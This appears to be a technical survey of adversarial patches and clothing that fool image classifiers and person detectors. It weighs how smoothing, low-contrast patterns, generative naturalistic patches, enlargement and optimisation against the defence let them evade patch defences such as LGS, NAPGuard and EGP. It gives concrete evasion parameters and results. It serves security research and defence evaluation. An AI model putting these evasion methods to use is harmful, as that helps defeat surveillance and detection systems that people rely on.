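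Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) got much worse results for LGS in *NAPGuard*. They measured how accurately each defence draws a box around the patch, and LGS had an AP50 of only 8.33% for AdvPatch. It marked many areas outside the patch, which sharply lowers its localisation score, but it may still protect the person detector. Zheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch with NutNet, which protected detectors best but was only average at locating patches. A low localisation score is therefore poor evidence that a patch has escaped a defence.

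### Blurring the patch during optimisation

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Countermeasure Design on Adversarial Patch Attacks*, smoothed patches to evade defences that look for high-frequency content. They used Brown and colleagues' method to make patches against the classifier ResNet-50. The patches were 70 pixels wide and covered about 10% of the image. After every 50 training images, they blended the patch with a blurred copy of itself and then continued optimising it. The blur used a Gaussian filter of size 5, and the blending coefficient was 0.2.

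They preferred this to adding a smoothing term to the loss, which they thought would pull a universal patch away from its target label. That objection seems too strong, since many universal patches are trained with a TV term, although most of those hide people instead of producing a chosen label.

The table shows how the blending affects waves of different lengths. It assumes that the coefficient is the blurred copy's share of the mixture and that the filter has the common weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, divided by 16.

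| Length of one cycle (pixels) | Contrast left after one blend (%) | After ten blends (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 11 |
| 4 | 85 | 20 |
| 8 | 95 | 57 |
| 16 | 99 | 86 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 96 |

Like a TV penalty, blending removes fine detail and mostly preserves broad patterns. Training used eight rounds of 1,000 images, enough for about 160 blends, which would remove the fine detail in the starting patch. Any fine detail in the finished patch is there because the optimiser kept adding it.

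The smoothed patches still reached 100% success against ResNet-50, but their average success against three other classifiers (VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) was lower than that of ordinary patches. Smoothing may have weakened the attack on ResNet-50 as well as its transfer to the other classifiers, because an attack that is stronger than it needs to be can lose some strength and still succeed every time.

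Fu and colleagues then took 3,000 successful attack images of each kind and applied several defences, including LGS, LanCe (which checks whether the region that most activates the classifier has the features expected of the predicted class), and a defence based on saliency maps. The defences that locate patches still had a considerable effect on the smoothed patches, but they lost more accuracy on them than on ordinary ones. This is the most direct evidence that smoothing helps a patch evade detection, but it shows that mild smoothing is not enough. The attackers knew the classifier but did not optimise the patches against any of the defences.

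The same paper describes "enhanced" patches, made by repeatedly retraining the classifier to resist early versions of the patch so that the optimiser had to find more convincing features of the target class. These patches transferred better and made LanCe much less effective, so an attacker facing a defence that checks content may gain more from changing the content than from smoothing.

### Fu and colleagues' multi-scale blur defence

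Fu and colleagues also proposed a defence, EGP, which exaggerates the remaining difference between a patch and its surroundings:

1. Compute a heatmap of the areas that most influence the classifier, and change only those areas.
2. Blur the image with Gaussian filters of sizes 5, 9 and 19, and take the differences between the blurred copies to get detail at several scales.
3. Multiply this detail by 5, limit it to the range from −1 to 1, and add it to the image.
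4. Extract detail again with filters of sizes 3, 5 and 11, and subtract it.

On a clean image, the last step roughly reverses the enhancement. A detail value of 0.1 becomes 0.5, which is within the range. A value of 0.4, more typical of a noisy patch, becomes 2 and gets cut to 1, so the subtraction cannot restore the original pattern. The paper describes the two sets of filters as sharing no sizes, although both include size 5.

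EGP beat the other defences on ordinary patches and reportedly also worked very well on smoothed ones. It takes 95 milliseconds per image. A larger multiplier protects better against patches, but beyond a certain point it also badly damages clean images.

The tests used patches optimised without EGP. With a multiplier of 5, detail below 0.2 never reaches the clipping limit, so an attacker could avoid clipping by keeping the patch's detail below that level at every scale.

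### Faint patches

Low contrast can get a patch past defences even if the patch isn't smooth. The attack in *IAP* (2025) chooses a patch's position and pixel changes so that people can barely see the patch. *IAP* tested patches that make a classifier answer "toaster" against six defences. Against SAC, which uses a trained segmentation network to outline patches, the faint patches succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the best of the other patch attacks.

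The attackers knew the classifier but made the patches before the defences were applied, so the result shows how a new kind of patch performs against existing defences. The six defences did not include LGS or ASD. The closest was Jedi, which is based on entropy, and the faint patches got past it too.

### How naturalistic patches become smooth

A naturalistic patch gets much of its smoothness from the generative model that produces it. The GNAP attack uses a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic pictures. The attacker searches for an input that makes the model produce a picture, such as one of a dog, that also fools the detector. DM-NAP, the attack in *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), does the same with a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise. Both attacks adjust the model's input or internal code instead of individual pixels, so neighbouring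 pixels tend to change together.

DM-NAP also has an explicit TV penalty:

$$\min_P\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}L_{det}(I^n_{P'})+\lambda\,L_{tv}(P')$$

Here $L_{det}$ is the highest product of the objectness and person scores, $P'$ is the picture after the diffusion model has processed the patch $P$, and $I^n_{P'}$ is the $n$-th photograph with $P'$ pasted in. The penalty therefore acts on a picture that the model has already made look natural, and neither the penalty's nor the model's contribution to the smoothness has been measured separately.

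Guesmi and colleagues instead penalise differences between the patch and a chosen harmless picture. Removing this similarity term turned the patch into conspicuous noise but made it more effective, reducing YOLOv3-tiny's mean average precision to 2.54%. The description of the test implies that the total variation term stayed in the loss. If so, it was too weak to prevent the noise on its own.

### Training a detector to find naturalistic patches

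Wu and colleagues designed NAPGuard on the assumption that the harmful part of a patch is mainly in its high frequencies, even if the patch looks natural. They retrained the object detector YOLOv5 to recognise a single class, "patch". During training, they also showed it a sharpened copy of each image,

$$G(x)=x-\nabla^2x,$$

where the Laplacian $\nabla^2x$ measures how a pixel differs from its neighbours. In a row with the values 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, sharpening changes the middle two values to 0.2 and 0.8, so the step between them grows from 0.2 to 0.6. According to the paper, sharpening makes the high frequencies of a patch and its surroundings more alike, which forces the detector to learn subtler signs of an attack.

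The training loss is

$$(1-\alpha)L_d+\alpha L_a+\beta L_p.$$

$L_d$ is the ordinary detection loss and $L_a$ is the same loss on the sharpened image. $L_p$ is the mean squared difference between the network's internal features for the two versions, so it encourages the network to respond to both in the same way. The weights are $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=10$.

When NAPGuard runs, it also blurs parts of the original image to suppress natural features. To choose where to blur, it filters out the image's high frequencies and selects pixels whose filtered value is more than two standard deviations above the mean. As written, this rule selects unusually bright areas, which are not necessarily the areas with the most natural detail.

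Wu and colleagues tested NAPGuard on 25 patches, 15 of them naturalistic, pasted into 9,266 training and test images. The table gives the AP50 for locating the patch. "Base" is the same YOLOv5 detector without the sharpening and blurring steps, and LAP is an attack that makes cartoon-like patches.

| Patch | LGS (%) | Base (%) | NAPGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 2.95 | 99.42 | 98.37 |
| AdvPatch | 8.33 | 87.83 | 96.95 |
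| AdvTexture | 13.13 | 69.51 | 94.20 |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 4.09 | 68.00 | 88.27 |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 6.38 | 54.48 | 98.66 |
| LAP (naturalistic) | 4.39 | 36.23 | 86.07 |
| All patches | 5.71 | 76.84 | 92.24 |

The paper's headline improvement of 60.24% is NAPGuard's lead, in percentage points, over Ad-YOLO, an earlier trained detector, on naturalistic patches. Its 38.10-point lead over the base detector is a fairer measure of the new steps' effect.

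Nearly all of this gain comes from training. On the full test set, the new training alone raised AP50 from 76.84% to 91.89%, while the blurring step alone raised it to 77.19%. Wu and colleagues also tried nearly the opposite rule, which blurs everything except areas with strong fine detail. Combined with the new training, this rule gave an AP50 of 92.76%, slightly higher than the original rule did.

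The result does not prove that aligning high frequencies caused the improvement, because sharpened copies also give the network more varied examples, which often improves a detector. LGS did badly on both noisy and naturalistic patches, so smoothness is unlikely to be the main reason for its low scores here. All the patches were ready-made, and Zhang and colleagues criticise NAPGuard for not including an adaptive test.

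### High frequencies or unfamiliar patches?

Zheng and colleagues dispute the frequency explanation. They found little difference in high-frequency content between noisy and naturalistic patches. Wu and colleagues had found naturalistic patches closer to clean images, but they compared one attack of each kind, while Zheng and colleagues compared three noisy attacks with two naturalistic ones.

The table gives AP50 for people before and after four defences. PAD looks for regions that differ from their surroundings in content and in how they respond to compression. NutNet is a network trained to reconstruct only clean images, so it masks regions it reconstructs poorly. TC-EGA is a version of AdvTexture that uses a generator.

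| Attack | No defence (%) | SAC (%) | PAD (%) | NAPGuard (%) | NutNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 73.55 | 79.21 | 68.03 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 52.37 | 68.36 | 74.36 | 72.32 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | 58.75 | 72.78 | 68.20 | 80.16 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 73.47 | 83.15 | 81.26 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 71.42 | 84.59 | 74.01 | 81.32 |

The defences raised AP50 only slightly against the two naturalistic attacks, partly because these attacks had lowered it less. Relative to the average AP50 of 92.70% without a patch, NAPGuard recovered 69% of the loss from AdvPatch but only 40% from GNAP and 13% from DM-NAP. PAD recovered 59%, 50% and 62% respectively. So naturalistic patches evade some defences much better than others.

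The benchmark's undefended figure of 30.74%, which the previous section quoted as an average, does not match the table, where the five attacks average 51.92%. The defended averages do match the table. The 30.74% may instead be the score under the strongest attack, averaged over detectors. If so, comparing the defended averages with it overstates the benefit of the defences by about 21 points.

Zheng and colleagues argue that naturalistic patches are hard to defend against because their data distribution differs from that of the patches defences were built to handle. They measured this difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares sets of images by the features a neural network extracts from them. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the distances between the three noisy attacks were 57 to 75, while the naturalistic patches were 149 to 173 away from the noisy ones.

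However, the naturalistic patches were farther from clean images than the noisy patches were, at distances of 156 and 159 compared with 91 to 127. They seem to evade trained detectors because they differ from the patches the detectors were trained on, not because they blend in with ordinary scenes.

Zheng and colleagues report an exception that supports this view. The TC-EGA patch made against YOLOv2 is not naturalistic, but its distance from the other noisy patches was 142 to 163. With NAPGuard protecting YOLOv2, AP50 was 47.48% against this patch, compared with 68.44% against AdvPatch and 72.87% against T-SEA.

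Retraining on a wider range of patches also helped. NAPGuard's AP50 rose from 71.37% to 85.71% against DM-NAP and from 50.21% to 70.89% against AdvTshirt. The training set included DM-NAP but not AdvTshirt, so part of the DM-NAP gain may come from recognising particular pictures. Neither of the two held-out attacks was naturalistic, so the comparison doesn't show how well the retrained defences would find a new naturalistic patch.

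For trained detectors, a patch's unfamiliarity explains the results better than its high frequencies do. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain how a patch gets past LGS or ASD, because these apply fixed rules and aren't trained on patches. A patch gets past those rules if its pixel differences or wavelet coefficients stay below a threshold, regardless of how familiar it looks.

### Patches optimised against the whole defence

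Zheng and colleagues adapted their attack to LGS by adding patch smoothness to the loss, and found that this bypassed LGS fairly easily. This comes close to testing whether smoothing evades the defence, but they did not vary the strength of the smoothing. Since most ordinary patches are already trained with a TV term, the result suggests that a patch can evade LGS, but only with a stronger penalty than usual. Chiang and colleagues had already broken LGS on classifiers by computing gradients through it.

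For NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO, Zheng and colleagues included the defence's own output in the loss. Among the defences that detect or segment patches, only PAD was largely unaffected by adaptive attacks, so learning from sharpened images did not make NAPGuard robust to an attacker who knew about the defence. PAD's result may partly reflect a weaker attack, because they could not compute gradients through its large segmentation model and instead made the patch resemble its surroundings.

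Optimising against a defence does not always produce a smooth patch. *PatchZero* (2022) describes a defence that trains a network to find patch pixels and then paints over them. Patches optimised against it looked more structured and less random when the target was an object detector, but denser and more granular when it was a video classifier. In one case, the defence missed a patch whose texture resembled the background, which again suggests that matching the surroundings can matter more than smoothness.

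Smoother or lower-contrast patches seem to work more consistently against defences that use fixed thresholds. Arvinte and colleagues saw smoother textures when they attacked their residual detector, and the most effective attack on ASD with a standard detector limited the patch's contrast.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

In October 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether one set of clothes could defeat several defences at once. They optimised the colours of a shirt and trousers on a 3D figure, using a TV penalty to help the pattern work in print. They also shifted the pattern slightly at each step so it would tolerate errors in tailoring and differences in body shape.

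One pattern targeted an undefended Faster R-CNN, and another targeted an adversarially trained version. The "ensemble" pattern targeted all three detectors together: those two and one protected by FNC, Yu and colleagues' defence, which limits the size of internal feature vectors. The researchers printed the patterns on cloth, had two people turn in circles in front of a camera, and counted an attack as successful when the detector found no correct box with a confidence above 0.5. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better for the defence.

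| Defence | Made against undefended detector (%) | Made against AT (%) | Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 67.97 | 96.09 |
| AT | 5.47 | 76.56 | 64.84 |
| FNC | 95.31 | 46.88 | 98.44 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 78.91 | 82.81 |
| IDBD | 25.00 | 50.78 | 69.53 |
| SAC | 96.09 | 67.97 | 96.09 |
| APE | 92.19 | 65.62 | 94.53 |
| UDF | 72.66 | 71.09 | 81.25 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 87.50 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 67.97 | 96.09 |

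IDBD combines entropy with pixel gradients, APE looks for unusual internal features, and UDF adds a trained frame around the image.

The ensemble clothes succeeded at least 64.84% of the time against all nine defences, although the optimisation included only two of them. The success rates against SAC and NAPGuard were identical to those against the undefended detector in every column, so these two defences apparently never changed an outcome. Both were trained to find patches and may not have detected a whole garment as one.

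The effect of the pattern is clearest with LGS. It reduced the success of the first set of clothes from 96.09% to 28.12%, even though those clothes also had a TV penalty. Against the clothes made for the adversarially trained detector, attacks succeeded more often with LGS than without it (78.91% versus 67.97%). This may be because patterns made against adversarially trained models rely more on low frequencies, as earlier work on classifiers suggests. LGS would then miss much of the pattern while still darkening useful parts of the picture. The researchers did not measure the spectra of the clothes, so this explanation is a guess.

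The percentages are consistent with a test of 128 frames, in which case the 64.84% result would be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because the frames come from videos of only two people.

The ensemble clothes succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence when viewed from directly in front. They worked less well from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. LGS became noticeably more effective when the person was more than six metres away.

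### What an attacker gives up by smoothing

The argument for detecting patches by their high-frequency noise is that smoothing limits the attacker's choices and so weakens the attack, which means a patch smooth enough to escape detection should do little harm. An attacker might compensate by using a larger area or a fainter pattern.

Smoothing limits the patterns an attacker can use. If a 300 by 300 pixel patch can contain no horizontal or vertical wave with a cycle shorter than 20 pixels, each colour channel has 961 independent values instead of 90,000, or about 1% as many. A TV penalty is less strict, because it discourages fine detail without ruling it out.

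It is less clear that smoothing weakens the attack much. Bagley and colleagues' superpixel patches had at most 4,000 separate colours, yet they beat patches with tens of thousands of independent pixels. Fu and colleagues found that smoothing didn't reduce success against the classifier they attacked, but did reduce it against other classifiers. Singh and colleagues' TV penalty also reduced transfer. Smoothing therefore seems to weaken an attack more when the attacker doesn't know the target model.

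Naturalistic patches are only limited evidence of a trade-off between smoothness and attack strength. Without a defence, person detectors kept an AP50 of 71% to 73% against them, compared with 34% to 44% against the noisy attacks in Zheng and colleagues' breakdown. But the two groups had similar high-frequency content, so smoothness can't explain most of that gap. Having to look like a dog probably weakens a patch far more than having to be smooth.

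Enlarging a patch can make up for lost strength. Zhang, Hu and colleagues enlarged AdvPatch to as much as 1.5 times its original width, but kept it at 300 by 300 pixels so that the number of adjustable values stayed the same. At the original size, FNC kept AP above 53%, compared with 37.30% for the undefended detector. At 1.5 times the width, a patch optimised against FNC eliminated FNC's advantage over the undefended detector. Enlarged patches made without knowledge of FNC still left AP above 60%, so covering more of the person does not explain the drop.

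Enlarging a patch should help it get past frequency-based defences as well as FNC, which is not frequency-based. If a pattern with a cycle of eight image pixels becomes 1.5 times as wide, its cycle grows to 12 pixels and its squared TV per pixel falls by more than half. The patch is then smoother in the image the defence receives, although the attacker has removed nothing from the design. However, a larger patch is easier to find. Zheng and colleagues observed that defences located larger patches more successfully but protected people less well against them.

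Lower contrast lets the attacker keep fine detail and still stay below a fixed threshold, rather than restoring strength lost through smoothing. Against ASD, this worked well with a standard detector but not with an adversarially trained one. A faint pattern can therefore replace a smooth one only if the detector behind the defence is still sensitive to small changes.
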